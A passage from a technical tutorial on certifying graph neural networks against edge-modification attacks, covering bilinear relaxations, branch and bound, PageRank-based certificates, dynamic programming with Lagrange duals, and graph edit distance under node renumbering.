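removes these points and keeps all six real rows. On a larger graph, one would have to derive the limit from degrees and budgets instead of a complete list.

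The entry constraints also let all three of the target's links vanish at once, although $q = 1$ permits only one. One way to bring the budgets back uses the fact that a surviving link never loses weight. Let $\hat A^0$ be the matrix of the observed graph, and define the shortfall of a link as

$$s_{ij} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat A_{ij}}{\hat A^0_{ij}}\right\}.$$

The shortfall is 1 for a deleted link and 0 for a surviving one. In every reachable matrix, the shortfalls therefore sum to at most $q$ over any node's links and at most $Q$ over all links. A linear program can express both conditions with one extra variable per link. These conditions still allow a link to lose half its weight, much as the relaxed feature set allows an attacker to remove half a word.

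### When both factors vary

The matrix $\hat A$ is now a variable, and a GCN multiplies by it in every layer. In the first layer, the features are fixed, so $XW^{(1)}$ is a known matrix and $\hat A X W^{(1)}$ is linear in $\hat A$. The limits on the entries of $\hat A$ then give valid limits on the input to each hidden unit, and the triangle relaxation applies to the ReLU as before.

In the second layer, $\hat A$ multiplies the hidden values, which themselves depend on $\hat A$. For a network with one hidden layer, the program is

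$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{n} \hat A_{tn}\, g_n + b^{(2)}_{y^*} - b^{(2)}_{y}$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
& \hat A \ \text{satisfies the entry, row and global constraints}, \\
& Z = \hat A X W^{(1)} + b^{(1)}, \\
& (Z_{nj}, H_{nj}) \ \text{satisfies the relaxed ReLU}, \\
& g_n = \sum_j H_{nj}\left(W^{(2)}_{jy^*} - W^{(2)}_{jy}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The sum in the objective runs over the target and its neighbours, and $g_n$ is the amount by which node $n$'s hidden vector favours the predicted class over the rival. All the constraints are linear, but the objective is not, because each term is a product of two variables. Such a term is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either variable when the other is fixed.

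Collecting the hidden values into $g_n$ keeps the number of products down to one for each node in the target's average, however many hidden units there are. A paper with five neighbours has six products. (With another hidden layer, products would also appear in the constraints.)

This is a jointly constrained bilinear program, meaning that the constraints tie the two factors, $\hat A$ and $g$, together. If they had separate constraints, one could fix $g$, move $\hat A$ to a corner of its polytope without raising the objective, and then do the same for $g$, so a minimum would always occur at a pair of corners. With joint constraints, the minimum can lie between corners, so checking every corner can miss it.

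### Replacing the product with linear inequalities

A problem with a single link shows what the products do to the bound. Let $a$ be the weight of the link between the target and a neighbour, with $a = 1/2$ if the link is genuine and $a = 0$ if it should be deleted. The neighbour has two hidden units. Unit 1 counts for the predicted class, and its input comes entirely from the target's own words, which reach the neighbour over the same link. Its output is $h = 8a$. Unit 2 always outputs 4 and counts against the predicted class. For simplicity, hold the rest of the margin at 0.75, so that the margin is

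$$a(h - 4) + 0.75, \qquad 0 \le a \le \tfrac12, \quad 0 \le h \le 4, \quad h = 8a.$$

The margin is 0.75 both with the link, where $h$ is 4, and without it, where $a$ is 0, so the prediction is robust.

To get a linear program, replace the product $ah$ with a new variable $p$ and give $p$ inequalities that the real product satisfies. These come from multiplying the limits on $a$ and $h$. Since $\frac12 - a$ and $4 - h$ are never negative, neither is their product, and expanding $(\frac12 - a)(4 - h) \ge 0$ gives

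$$ah \ge 4a + \tfrac12 h - 2.$$

Multiplying the two lower limits gives $ah \ge 0$, and the two mixed pairs give upper limits on $ah$. McCormick published these four inequalities in 1976. They are the tightest convex description of a product over a rectangle. According to *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026), they are now standard in global optimisation software.

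The inequalities can still be loose inside it. The linear program's minimum of $p - 4a + 0.75$ is −0.25, at $a = 1/4$ and $h = 2$, where the inequalities allow $p = 0$ although the real product is 0.5. The linear program therefore can't certify this node, even though it is robust.

In general, the gap between $ah$ and its lower limit is largest at the centre of the rectangle, where it is a quarter of the rectangle's area. The rectangle here has area 2, so the largest gap is 0.5. Multiplying constraints and replacing the products with new variables is called the reformulation-linearisation technique. Zügner and Günnemann found it too loose on its own and used it as the baseline for their method.

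### Splitting the rectangle

Smaller rectangles have smaller gaps. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026), which uses the same inequalities in economics, notes that the relaxation becomes exact when either interval shrinks to a point. Branch and bound uses this by splitting the problem wherever the relaxation is loose.

*Jointly constrained semidefinite bilinear programming with an application to Dobrushin curves* (Huber, König and Tomamichel, 2018) describes the standard algorithm, which Al-Khayyal and Falk developed. The algorithm keeps a list of boxes that together cover all permitted values. Each box has one rectangle for each product.

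1. In each box, solve the linear program. Its minimum is a lower bound on the bilinear objective in that box.
2. Put the solution back into the real objective, with the actual products. Since the solution satisfies all the constraints, the result is an upper bound on the minimum.
3. The smallest lower bound over all boxes is a lower bound for the whole problem, and the smallest upper bound is an upper bound for the whole problem.
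4. Take the box with the smallest lower bound, find the product with the largest gap, and cut its rectangle into four at the solution. Repeat from step 1 with the new boxes.

In the example, the first linear program gives a lower bound of −0.25. The actual value at its solution is $0.25 \cdot (2-4) + 0.75 = 0.25$, which is the upper bound. The algorithm cuts the rectangle at $(a, h) = (1/4, 2)$.

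In the piece with $a \le 1/4$ and $h \le 2$, the new upper limits give $ah \ge 2a + \frac14 h - \frac12$. On the line $h = 8a$, the right-hand side is $4a - 0.5$, so the margin is at least $(4a - 0.5) - 4a + 0.75 = 0.25$. The piece with $a \ge 1/4$ and $h \ge 2$ has the same inequality and bound. The other two pieces meet the line only at $a = 1/4$, $h = 2$, where the margin is also 0.25. One split therefore raises the lower bound for the whole problem from −0.25 to 0.25, which certifies the node.

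This result depends on the joint constraint $h = 8a$. Without it, the program could combine the full link with $h = 0$ and reach a margin of −1.25. Splitting wouldn't help, because −1.25 would be the true minimum of the looser problem.

*On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* uses the constraint more directly, replacing the rectangle with a polygon that encloses the permitted pairs more closely. In its tests, this strengthened the first relaxation and reduced the number of boxes overall, but solving times stayed about the same.

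Zügner and Günnemann developed a branch-and-bound scheme for GCNs, and report that it converges faster and gives tighter bounds than the standard one. Each step is still a linear program, so ordinary solvers can solve it.

### Why the search can stop at zero

Finding the exact minimum of a bilinear program can take infinitely many steps, so the general algorithm stops when its lower and upper bounds on the minimum are within a chosen tolerance of each other. A certificate depends only on the sign of the minimum, so Zügner and Günnemann stop as soon as the lower bound rises above zero or the upper bound falls below it.

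If the lower bound becomes positive, the margin against this rival is positive on every graph in $\mathcal{A}_{q,Q}$. Once the same holds for every other rival, the prediction is certified.

If the upper bound becomes negative, the program contains a point with a negative margin. Further splitting can't remove that point, so the lower bound will never become positive. The method then stops without a decision, because a negative upper bound doesn't show that the node is vulnerable.

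The point may not correspond to any graph. In the one-link problem, lower the constant from 0.75 to 0.4:

| | Constant 0.75 | Constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real margin, with or without the link | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Minimum of the bilinear program | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| Minimum of the first linear program | −0.25 | −0.6 |
| Outcome | Certified after one split | No decision |

The value −0.1 occurs at $a = 1/4$, but a real link has a weight of 1/2 or 0. Both weights give a margin of 0.4, so the prediction is robust. Branch and bound closes the gap caused by the products, but it does not remove the fractional matrices or the ReLU triangles.

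To test this solution as an attack, one would first have to round it to an actual graph, for example by deleting the links whose entries are closest to zero, and then run the real network on that graph. The feature method doesn't need this rounding step because it selects whole flips.

With the exact encoding in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024), any permitted solution with a negative objective is a real attack. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) reports a verifier that handles both added and deleted links in networks of up to four layers. Ladner and colleagues instead extend a sound but incomplete method to cases where features and links are uncertain at the same time.

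### What the 2020 experiments found

Zügner and Günnemann tested the method on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed. On Cora-ML, they compared it with the plain linear relaxation at budgets $(q, Q)$ of (1, 1), (3, 5) and (5, 10). Branch and bound certified many more papers, up to twice as many by their account. Both methods were applied to the same predictions, so the extra certificates come entirely from tighter bounds, not from more robust networks.

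About 80% of the searches on Cora-ML ended within 50 iterations, and certifying a paper takes one search per rival class. The 80% includes searches that ended without a decision, so the share of robust papers could be much lower.

The choice of solver affects the results too. According to the notes to Zügner and Günnemann's published code, exact reproduction may require CPLEX, a commercial program. The open-source alternative, ECOS, is slower and fails on some instances, which gives slightly lower numbers. If a failed search leaves a paper uncertified, these failures reduce how many papers are certified but don't make any certificate invalid.

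They also report that changing a single link can change the predicted label of up to 11% of nodes. That would be a lot for one link, though "up to" allows for a smaller share. If the 11% are the nodes without a certificate at $(1, 1)$, fewer may actually be vulnerable. This would be easy to check, since with $Q = 1$ one can try every deletion.

The last experiment compared ways of training the network on all three graphs. Adversarial training didn't seem to improve provable robustness. Only the certified training from 2019 consistently did, although it assumes an attacker who changes words, not links. Its robust hinge loss encourages large worst-case margins, and a prediction with a larger margin can withstand more changes of any kind, which may be why the benefit carried over to removed edges. Because the comparison measured certificates, part of the gain could also come from the networks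 being easier to verify.

In later experiments by Gosch and colleagues, adversarial training raised certified accuracy, even for a plain GCN, so the earlier negative result does not hold in general.

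## What does it take to certify against added edges, or for whole graphs?

An attacker who can add links has far more options than one who can only remove them. The version of Cora-ML used in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* has 5,278 links and about 3.66 million unlinked pairs of papers, nearly 700 for every link. An attacker could remove two links in about 14 million ways, but could add two in about 6.7 trillion.

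Added links can also enlarge a target's two-hop neighbourhood, which deletions never do. A single new link can connect the target to any paper in the graph and bring that paper's neighbours within two hops, so no part of the graph is safe to discard. The bilinear method of Zügner and Günnemann also relies on degrees never rising, which fails when links are added. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* describes an exact solver that can handle added links, but on citation graphs it allows only removals because the set of possible graphs would otherwise be too large to search.

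Two certificates, from 2019 and 2020, cover added edges. Both depend on choosing a network in which each node's edges affect the result separately.

### Redirecting a random walk

Bojchevski and Günnemann worked with a network called π-PPNP. It first uses an ordinary neural network to give each node a score for every class, based only on that node's features. It then spreads these scores over the graph by personalised PageRank. To classify node $t$, it uses a random walk that starts at $t$. At each step, the walk follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ or jumps back to $t$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The final scores of $t$ are the average of all nodes' scores, weighted by how often the walk visits each node.

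An attacker who changes links can't change the scores, only where the walk goes. Let $s_v$ be the score of node $v$ for the predicted class minus its score for the rival class, before spreading, and let $m_v$ be the same difference afterwards. Then

$$m_v = (1-\alpha)\,s_v + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{d_v}\sum_{u:\,v \to u} m_u ,$$

where the sum runs over the nodes that $v$ links to and $d_v$ is their number. The margin of a node is thus a mixture of its own score difference and the average margin of its neighbours.

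Under local budgets alone, this makes the attacker's problem easy. Links are directed here, so the links that leave $v$ affect only the average at $v$. Lowering that average lowers $m_v$, which never raises the margins of nodes that link to $v$. The attacker can therefore minimize every node's margin with the same edited graph.

Problems of this kind are called Markov decision processes. The state is the node where the walk currently stands, the action is the choice of links that leave it, and the attacker's reward at $v$ is $-s_v$. A policy fixes an action for every state, so each policy is one edited graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann find the best one by policy iteration:

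1. Solve the linear equations above for the margins in the current graph.
2. At each node, compare every changeable link with the current average over that node's neighbours. Adding a link helps the attacker if it leads to a node with a margin below the average, and removing one helps if it leads to a node above the average.
3. Starting again from the original graph, make the most helpful changes at each node, up to its local budget.
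4. Repeat until the graph stops changing.

For example, let $\alpha = 1/2$. Nodes $t$ and $a$ link to each other and both have $s = 2$. Nodes $c$ and $d$ link to each other, with $s_c = 3$ and $s_d = -6$. The attacker may add up to two links at each node but may not remove any or link a node to itself.

| Graph | $m_t$ and $m_a$ | $m_c$ | $m_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| $t$ and $a$ link to $c$ and $d$ | 0.6 | 0 | −3 |
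| $t$ and $a$ link to $d$ only | 0.33 | 0 | −3 |

In the original graph, the only neighbour of $t$ has a margin of 2, so links to $c$ and $d$ both seem to help the attack. With both added, the average over the neighbours of $t$ is −0.8. The link to $c$ now raises that average, so the next round drops it, and after that nothing changes. The worst margin of $t$ is therefore exactly 0.33, and no allowed set of added links can change the label of $t$. If the worst margin had been negative, the final graph would have been a working attack, so the method decides every node except those whose worst margin is exactly zero.

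The worst graph is the same for every target node, so one run per ordered pair of classes certifies all the nodes. Cora-ML has seven classes, so it needs 42 runs.

### Why a global budget makes this hard

Suppose the attacker in the example may add only one link in total. The worst choice for target $t$ is a link from $t$ to $d$, which lowers $m_t$ to 0.57, while the worst choice for target $a$ is a link from $a$ to $d$. The worst graph now depends on the target, and changes at different nodes share one budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the general problem is at least as hard as choosing $k$ new links to raise a web page's PageRank as much as possible, a problem with no known fast exact algorithm.

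They therefore use a lower bound instead. A linear program can describe the walk by how often it uses each link, called the link's flow. All links that leave the same node carry the same flow, so a linear constraint can count the changes at that node. Counting changes across nodes requires dividing each flow by the number of visits to its node. That number is also a variable, so the constraint becomes quadratic.

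The relaxation uses the same reformulation-linearisation technique as the baseline for deletions. Let $x_i$ measure the visits to node $i$, and let $\bar x_i$ be an upper limit on $x_i$ over all allowed graphs. Each change at node $i$ uses up $x_i/\bar x_i$ of the global budget instead of 1. If the walk visits a node a quarter as often as it could, four changes there use up one unit of the budget. The program may undercount changes but never overcounts them, so every real attack within the budget remains feasible and the bound is valid. Policy iteration computes the limits $\bar x_i$, with a reward of 1 at node $i$ and 0 elsewhere.

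### What the exactness costs

The certificate doesn't apply to an ordinary GCN. A two-layer GCN has a ReLU between its two averaging steps, so the hidden values depend on the links and the margin isn't linear in the visit frequencies. π-PPNP applies all its nonlinear steps before it uses the graph. The certificate also covers label propagation, which spreads the known labels instead of learned scores, and feature propagation, which spreads the features and then applies a linear classifier.

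Bojchevski and Günnemann also changed the averaging. The original PPNP network normalises links as a GCN does. They used $D^{-1}A$ instead, where each weight depends on only one node's degree, and report similar accuracy.

The model treats links as directed, so in an undirected graph, where each link appears twice in the adjacency matrix, the attacker can add one direction without the other. Certificates are still valid under the same local budgets, because the model also includes every attack that changes both directions. With a global budget, each undirected link counts as two changes. However, if the method finds an attack that uses one-way links, that attack doesn't prove that the undirected graph is vulnerable.

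### Results on citation graphs

The 2019 experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with $\alpha = 0.85$ and a local budget of $\max(d_v - 11 + s,\, 0)$ at node $v$, where $s$ is the attack strength. In one setting the attacker could add or remove any link outside a fixed spanning tree, and in another the attacker could only remove links. Many more nodes were robust in the second setting. Because the certificate is exact, this difference comes from the attacks and not from a looser bound.

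The budget rule makes nodes with few links easier to certify. At $s = 6$, the attacker can't change any outgoing links of a paper that has five or fewer, and most papers in a sparse citation graph probably fall in this group. The certified shares are therefore not comparable with those for a fixed budget at every node.

Lowering $\alpha$, which keeps the walk closer to its start, made predictions considerably more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training on the worst-case margin for removed links raised the certified share by about 13% at the attack strength used in training. On Citeseer it also raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.70 to between 0.72 and 0.73.

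Policy iteration needed only a few rounds even with 10,000 changeable links, and took a few seconds. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* uses a version of the method that also allows unequal edit costs. In its larger experiments, training a π-PPNP network and certifying it at ten attack strengths took 126 minutes on average.

### One term for each node of a whole graph

In graph classification, the network gives one label to a whole graph, such as a protein. Every node contributes to that label, so the analysis cannot be limited to one node's neighbourhood. *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificate for GCNs on this task when an attacker can add and remove links under both a local and a global budget.

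Their network has one graph convolution, a pooling step that averages the hidden vectors of all $n$ nodes, and a linear layer with weights $U$. The averaging is again by $D^{-1}$. If $A_i$ is row $i$ of the adjacency matrix, $e_i$ adds the self-loop and $d_i$ is the degree with the self-loop, the margin is

$$F(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(A_i), \qquad f_i(A_i) = \frac{1}{n\,d_i}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big((A_i + e_i)XW\big)\,(U_{y^*} - U_y),$$

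where $U_{y^*}$ and $U_y$ are the columns of $U$ for the predicted class and the rival. Each term depends on a single row. Pooling can also use unequal weights, as long as they don't depend on the links.

We first assume that the attacker may change $A_{ij}$ without changing $A_{ji}$. For each node $i$ and each $k$ up to the local budget $q$, we compute $a_i(k)$, the lowest value of $f_i$ after exactly $k$ changes in row $i$. We then decide how many changes to make in each row, with at most $2Q$ in total, because the global budget of $Q$ links allows $2Q$ changed entries.

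Taking the most harmful change at each step can fail, as these values for two nodes show:

| Changes in the row | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.05 |

With two changes in total, the greedy rule first picks row 2, which lowers the margin by 0.2, and then row 1, which lowers it by 0.1. The margin falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Making both changes in row 1 instead would lower the margin to 0.1.

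Jin and colleagues use dynamic programming instead. Let $T_i(j)$ be the lowest total for the first $i$ nodes with exactly $j$ changes. Then

$$T_i(j) = \min_{0 \le k \le q} \big\{\, T_{i-1}(j-k) + a_i(k) \,\big\}.$$

The program fills in this table one node at a time and reads the answer from the last row. The number of steps is proportional to $nqQ$.

Sorting is enough to compute each $a_i(k)$ if there is no ReLU. Computing it exactly with a ReLU requires trying every set of $k$ links, which means 4,495 sets per node for a graph of 32 nodes and $k = 3$. This is feasible for tiny budgets. For larger budgets, replacing the ReLU with a linear lower bound gives a lower bound on $a_i(k)$.

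### Restoring the symmetry

The attack that gives the margin of 0.1 in the last example changes two entries in one row, but adding an undirected link changes one entry in each of two rows. If the graph is undirected, that attack is impossible and the bound is too low.

The symmetry condition $A_{ij} = A_{ji}$ ties the rows together, so the dynamic program can't enforce it directly. Jin and colleagues use a Lagrange dual, which moves the condition into the objective. For any multipliers $\lambda_{ij}$,

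$$\min_{A\ \text{symmetric}} F(A) \;\ge\; \min_{A} \Big\{ F(A) + \sum_{i<j} \lambda_{ij}\,(A_{ij} - A_{ji}) \Big\},$$

with the same budgets on both sides. The extra term is zero for every symmetric matrix, so it doesn't change the margin of any real attack. It also splits into rows, so the dynamic program still solves the right-hand side.

Suppose a graph has a margin of 2 and one absent link, between $i$ and $j$. Setting $A_{ij}$ to 1 lowers the contribution of $i$ by 3, and setting $A_{ji}$ to 1 raises the contribution of $j$ by 2. Adding the undirected link therefore leaves a margin of 1, and the prediction is robust. If an attacker could set $A_{ij}$ to 1 without also setting $A_{ji}$, the margin would fall to −1.

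| $\lambda_{ij}$ | Effect of $A_{ij}=1$ | Effect of $A_{ji}=1$ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The multiplier shifts the harm from one direction of an edge to the other until adding only one direction has no advantage. The method raises $\lambda_{ij}$ whenever the current solution uses $A_{ij}$ without $A_{ji}$, and lowers it in the opposite case. As with $\Omega$ in the feature certificate, the search can stop at any point and still give a valid bound. In larger problems, even the best bound may lie below the true minimum because the entries of $A$ must be 0 or 1.

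### The convex envelope

Jin and colleagues also offer a second certificate, which avoids trying every set of links for the ReLU. It allows fractional links, as the polytope for features allows fractional words, but it must also handle the division by the degree. Suppose a node contributes −2 without a link and −1 with it, because the link only doubles its degree. With half a link, the formula gives $-2/1.5 \approx -1.33$, which is above −1.5, the average of −2 and −1. The function is concave here, so the method replaces it with a convex one.

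The convex envelope of a function is the highest convex function that never exceeds it. In this example it is the straight line from −2 to −1. For a general function $h$, its value at $z$ is

$$h^{**}(z) = \max_{r}\ \min_{w}\ \big\{\, r^{\top}(z - w) + h(w) \,\big\}.$$

Each $r$ sets the slope of a flat surface, the inner minimum raises that surface until it touches $h$ from below, and the outer maximum picks the slope whose surface is highest at $z$.

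The method first replaces each unstable ReLU that counts against the predicted class with the upper line of its triangle relaxation. The other units are already convex and keep their exact ReLU. The remaining problem is convex for a fixed degree, so finding the inner minimum only requires scanning over the possible degrees.

Minimising the sum of the envelopes over a polytope of fractional graphs then gives the certificate. Jin and colleagues do this with the conditional gradient method. Each step approximates the sum by a linear function, finds the corner of the polytope where the linear function is lowest, and moves part of the way towards that corner.

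Stopping early is riskier here than with the Lagrange dual, because an unfinished minimisation gives a value above the minimum, and treating that value as a lower bound could certify a vulnerable graph. Jin and colleagues give a correction, based on the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents, but the calculation has to include it. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* says that this optimisation "may be numerically unstable" and that the published code uses an entirely different solver. It therefore extends only the Lagrange method to other edit costs. It also describes the two guarantees as similarly strong, whereas Jin and colleagues call the envelope's results clearly better in the same comparison.

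### Results on small graphs

The main experiment used Enzymes, a set of 600 protein graphs in six classes, with a median of 32 nodes per graph. The global budget ranged from 1 to 20 links. A node's local budget was $s$ minus the difference between the highest degree in the graph and the node's own degree, or zero if this was negative, so at low $s$ the attacker could edit links only at the best-connected nodes. At $s = 3$, about 60% of nodes had a positive budget.

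To check how tight the certificates were, Jin and colleagues designed a new attack on the same networks. For networks without a ReLU, almost every graph was either certified or successfully attacked. With the ReLU, fewer than 20% of graphs were undecided. On NCI1, a set of molecular graphs, however, the undecided share at low attack strengths was larger without the ReLU than with it. Certified training increased the number of certificates.

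These networks were not accurate, however. In a comparison of pooling methods on Enzymes, average pooling was 31.6% accurate with the ReLU and 29.1% without it, while random guessing among the six classes would be about 17% accurate. Many of the certificates must therefore be for wrong labels. On PROTEINS, another set of protein graphs, ordinary training without the ReLU produced a network for which every graph was certified at every budget tested, possibly because the network hardly used the links.

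A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) questioned whether the method could handle larger graphs. Jin and colleagues responded by testing it on a dataset whose graphs have a median of 284 nodes. The time per graph and rival class rose from 0.37 to 7.3 seconds without the ReLU, and from 1 to 28 seconds with it, which is roughly quadratic growth in the number of nodes.

| | Bojchevski and Günnemann | Jin and colleagues |
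|---|---|---|
| Edits allowed | Added and removed links, each direction separately | Added and removed undirected links |
| Architecture | Fixed node scores spread by personalised PageRank | One graph convolution, weighted-average pooling and a linear layer |
| Exactness | Exact under local budgets, a lower bound with a global one | A lower bound for undirected graphs |
| Cost | Seconds for 10,000 nodes under local budgets, removals only | 0.4 to 28 seconds per graph and class, for medians of 32 to 284 nodes |

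Neither method certifies the usual two-layer GCN for node classification against added links. With two layers, each node's contribution depends on other nodes' links as well as its own. Jin and colleagues sketch an extension for graph classification that bounds these interactions by their largest possible curvature, so that the dynamic program applies again. However, their experiments use only one layer.

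## Why measure an attack by graph edit distance, and when does an older certificate already cover it?

The certificates so far limit the attacker by counting changed words or links. That count compares two graphs node by node, so it depends on how the nodes are numbered. In a citation database the numbers are fixed, but two chemists who enter the same molecule may number its atoms differently. The count of changed entries could then be large even though the molecule is the same.

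### The same graph with every entry changed

Take four nodes in a row, with links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Now renumber them, so that node 1 becomes 3, node 2 becomes 1, node 3 becomes 4 and node 4 becomes 2. The row now reads 3–1–4–2. The adjacency matrices before and after are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

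Every off-diagonal entry is different. Three links have been removed and three added, which is the largest change possible with four nodes, yet the graph is still four nodes in a row. Deleting the link 2–3 from the original counts as a single change, although it splits the row into two pairs.

A bigger budget doesn't fix this. A budget of six link changes would cover the renumbered row, but four nodes have only six pairs, so it would also cover all 64 possible graphs, including the one with no links.

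### Graph edit distance

Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one turns it into the other. The graph edit distance between two graphs is the least total cost of edits that turn the first into a graph isomorphic to the second. Alberto Sanfeliu and King-Sun Fu formalised the idea in 1983 for pattern recognition. *Comparing Stars* (Zeng, Tung and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical use in that field, where a program turns an image into a graph and looks for the most similar graph in a database of known objects. The program needs a distance because noise makes an exact match unlikely.

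If both graphs have the same number of nodes and every edit adds or removes one link at a cost of 1, the distance is

$$d_{\text{edit}}(A, A') = \tfrac12 \min_{P}\, \|A - PA'P^{\top}\|_0 ,$$

where $P$ runs over all permutation matrices, one for each way to renumber the nodes. The factor of 1/2 is there because each link appears twice in the matrix. The renumbered row is at distance 0 from the original, and the broken row is at distance 1.

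*Some Thoughts on Graph Similarity* (Grohe, 2024) gives an equivalent formula without matrices. The distance is the total number of edges in the two graphs minus twice the number of edges in the largest subgraph they share. For example, a path of four nodes and a star with three arms have three edges each and share a subgraph with two edges, so their distance is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

This formula also shows why the distance is hard to compute. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the links that visits every node exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. A ring of $n$ nodes has $n$ links, so its distance from a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ links is $m + n$ minus twice the number of shared links. This distance is as low as $m - n$ only if the graph shares all $n$ of the ring's links, which means that the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast test for whether the edit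 distance is below a threshold would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

The problem stays NP-hard even for trees, according to *Graph Similarity and Approximate Isomorphism* (2018). In 2009 Zeng and colleagues put the practical limit of exact search at about 12 nodes. The number of ways to renumber the nodes grows from 24 for four nodes to more than $10^{8000}$ for the 2,708 papers of Cora-ML.

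### Three requirements on a distance

There are many ways to make a distance ignore node numbers. A distance of zero between all graphs would do it. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann narrow the choice to one. Write $G = (X, A)$ for a graph with its features and $P \bullet G = (PX, PAP^{\top})$ for the same graph renumbered. Let $d$ be the ordinary count of changed entries. They require a new distance $\hat d$ with these properties:

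1. Renumbering the changed graph makes no difference: $\hat d(G, P \bullet G') = \hat d(G, G')$ for every $P$.
2. Graphs that were close stay close: $\hat d(G, G') \le d(G, G')$.
3. Among all functions with the first two properties, $\hat d$ is the largest.

The third requirement rules out the zero distance. Proposition 1 of the paper states that exactly one function meets all three:

$$\hat d(G, G') = \min_{P}\, d(G, P \bullet G').$$

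By the first two requirements, $\hat d(G, G') = \hat d(G, P \bullet G') \le d(G, P \bullet G')$ for every $P$, so no permissible function can exceed the minimum of the right-hand side over $P$. This minimum is itself permissible. Renumbering $G'$ beforehand only changes the order in which the minimum runs through the renumberings, so its value stays the same. It also never exceeds $d(G, G')$, because one choice of $P$ leaves the numbering unchanged.

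Schuchardt and colleagues call this the action-induced distance. For graphs, it is the graph edit distance, up to the factor of 1/2 for undirected links. They claim only to have justified its use in defining robustness, not to have invented it. The same construction works for other symmetries, such as rotations of a point cloud.

The attacker's set now contains every graph that results from edits within the budget followed by any renumbering of the nodes. For the row of four nodes and a budget of one link, the ordinary set contains the row itself and the six graphs that differ from it in one link. Adding all their renumbered copies increases the set from 7 graphs to 42 of the 64 possible.

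### Predictions that move with their nodes

The definition of a robust prediction has to change too. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 of the row are papers on theory (T) and nodes 3 and 4 are papers on vision (V). The correct list of labels is (T, T, V, V) before the renumbering and (T, V, T, V) after it. Two entries have changed, although every paper has kept its label. If robustness meant that the list stays the same, even a perfect classifier would not be robust.

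Taking the minimum over renumberings of the output as well would be too lenient. A network that answered (V, T, V, T) on the renumbered graph would have every paper wrong, but one could still rearrange its answer into (T, T, V, V). The comparison has to undo the particular renumbering that the input went through. The 2023 definition therefore calls the predictions $f(G)$ robust if

$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(G),\; P^{-1} f(P \bullet G')\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and every } G' \text{ with } d(G, G') \le \varepsilon .$$

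$d_{\text{out}}$ counts the labels that differ, and $\delta$ is the number of differences we tolerate. To certify a single paper, we set $\delta = 0$, undo the renumbering, and then compare only that paper's label. If we read off entry $t$ before undoing the renumbering, we would compare two different papers. In graph classification the whole graph has a single label, so this step is unnecessary.

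### Why the older certificates already cover edit distance

A model has isomorphism equivariance if renumbering the nodes of its input renumbers its predictions in the same way and changes nothing else:

$$f(P \bullet G) = P f(G) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } G.$$

A GCN has this property. Renumbering turns $A + I$ into $P(A + I)P^{\top}$, and each node takes its degree along, so the message-passing matrix becomes $P\hat A P^{\top}$. If the vectors that enter a layer are $PH$ instead of $H$, the layer computes

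$$\sigma\big(P\hat A P^{\top} P H W + b\big) = \sigma\big(P\hat A H W + b\big) = P\,\sigma\big(\hat A H W + b\big),$$

because $P^{\top}P = I$, the offsets are the same for every node, and $\sigma$ treats all rows alike. The features start out as $PX$, so by repeating this step one reaches the output with nothing changed but the order of the rows.

Proposition 2 states that for an equivariant model, predictions are robust in the new sense if and only if they are robust in the ordinary sense, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For any edited graph $G'$ and any renumbering $P$,

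$$P^{-1} f(P \bullet G') = P^{-1} P f(G') = f(G').$$

The new condition is therefore $d_{\text{out}}(f(G), f(G')) \le \delta$ for every $G'$ with $d(G, G') \le \varepsilon$. It does not depend on $P$ and is the ordinary definition of robustness, which proves both directions.

One direction doesn't need equivariance, so it holds even for a model that depends on node order. If predictions are robust in the new sense, taking $P$ to be the identity shows that they are also robust in the ordinary sense. An ordinary attack that succeeds therefore also succeeds under the new definition.

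For a GCN, a certificate against counted changes therefore also holds for all the renumbered copies. If it covers the seven graphs around the row of four nodes, it covers all 42. Zügner and Günnemann's certificates need no new calculation, not even of an edit distance, because the proof covers edits to the graph as it is numbered and equivariance extends the result to the renumbered copies.

The local budget also still applies. It limits the edits at each node before the renumbering, so the certificate covers graphs that edits within both budgets can produce, in any numbering. It may still not cover a graph at edit distance 10 if all ten edits have to be at one node and the local budget is 5.

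The extra coverage is limited, since the added graphs are copies of ones the certificate already covered. If we don't know which nodes of a second graph correspond to which nodes of the first, deciding whether the certificate covers it still requires solving the hard edit-distance problem. However, any matching of the nodes that needs few enough edits proves that the graph is covered, and Zeng and colleagues offer fast methods for finding good matchings. If those methods find no matching within the budget, the second graph may or may not be covered.

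### Models that depend on node order

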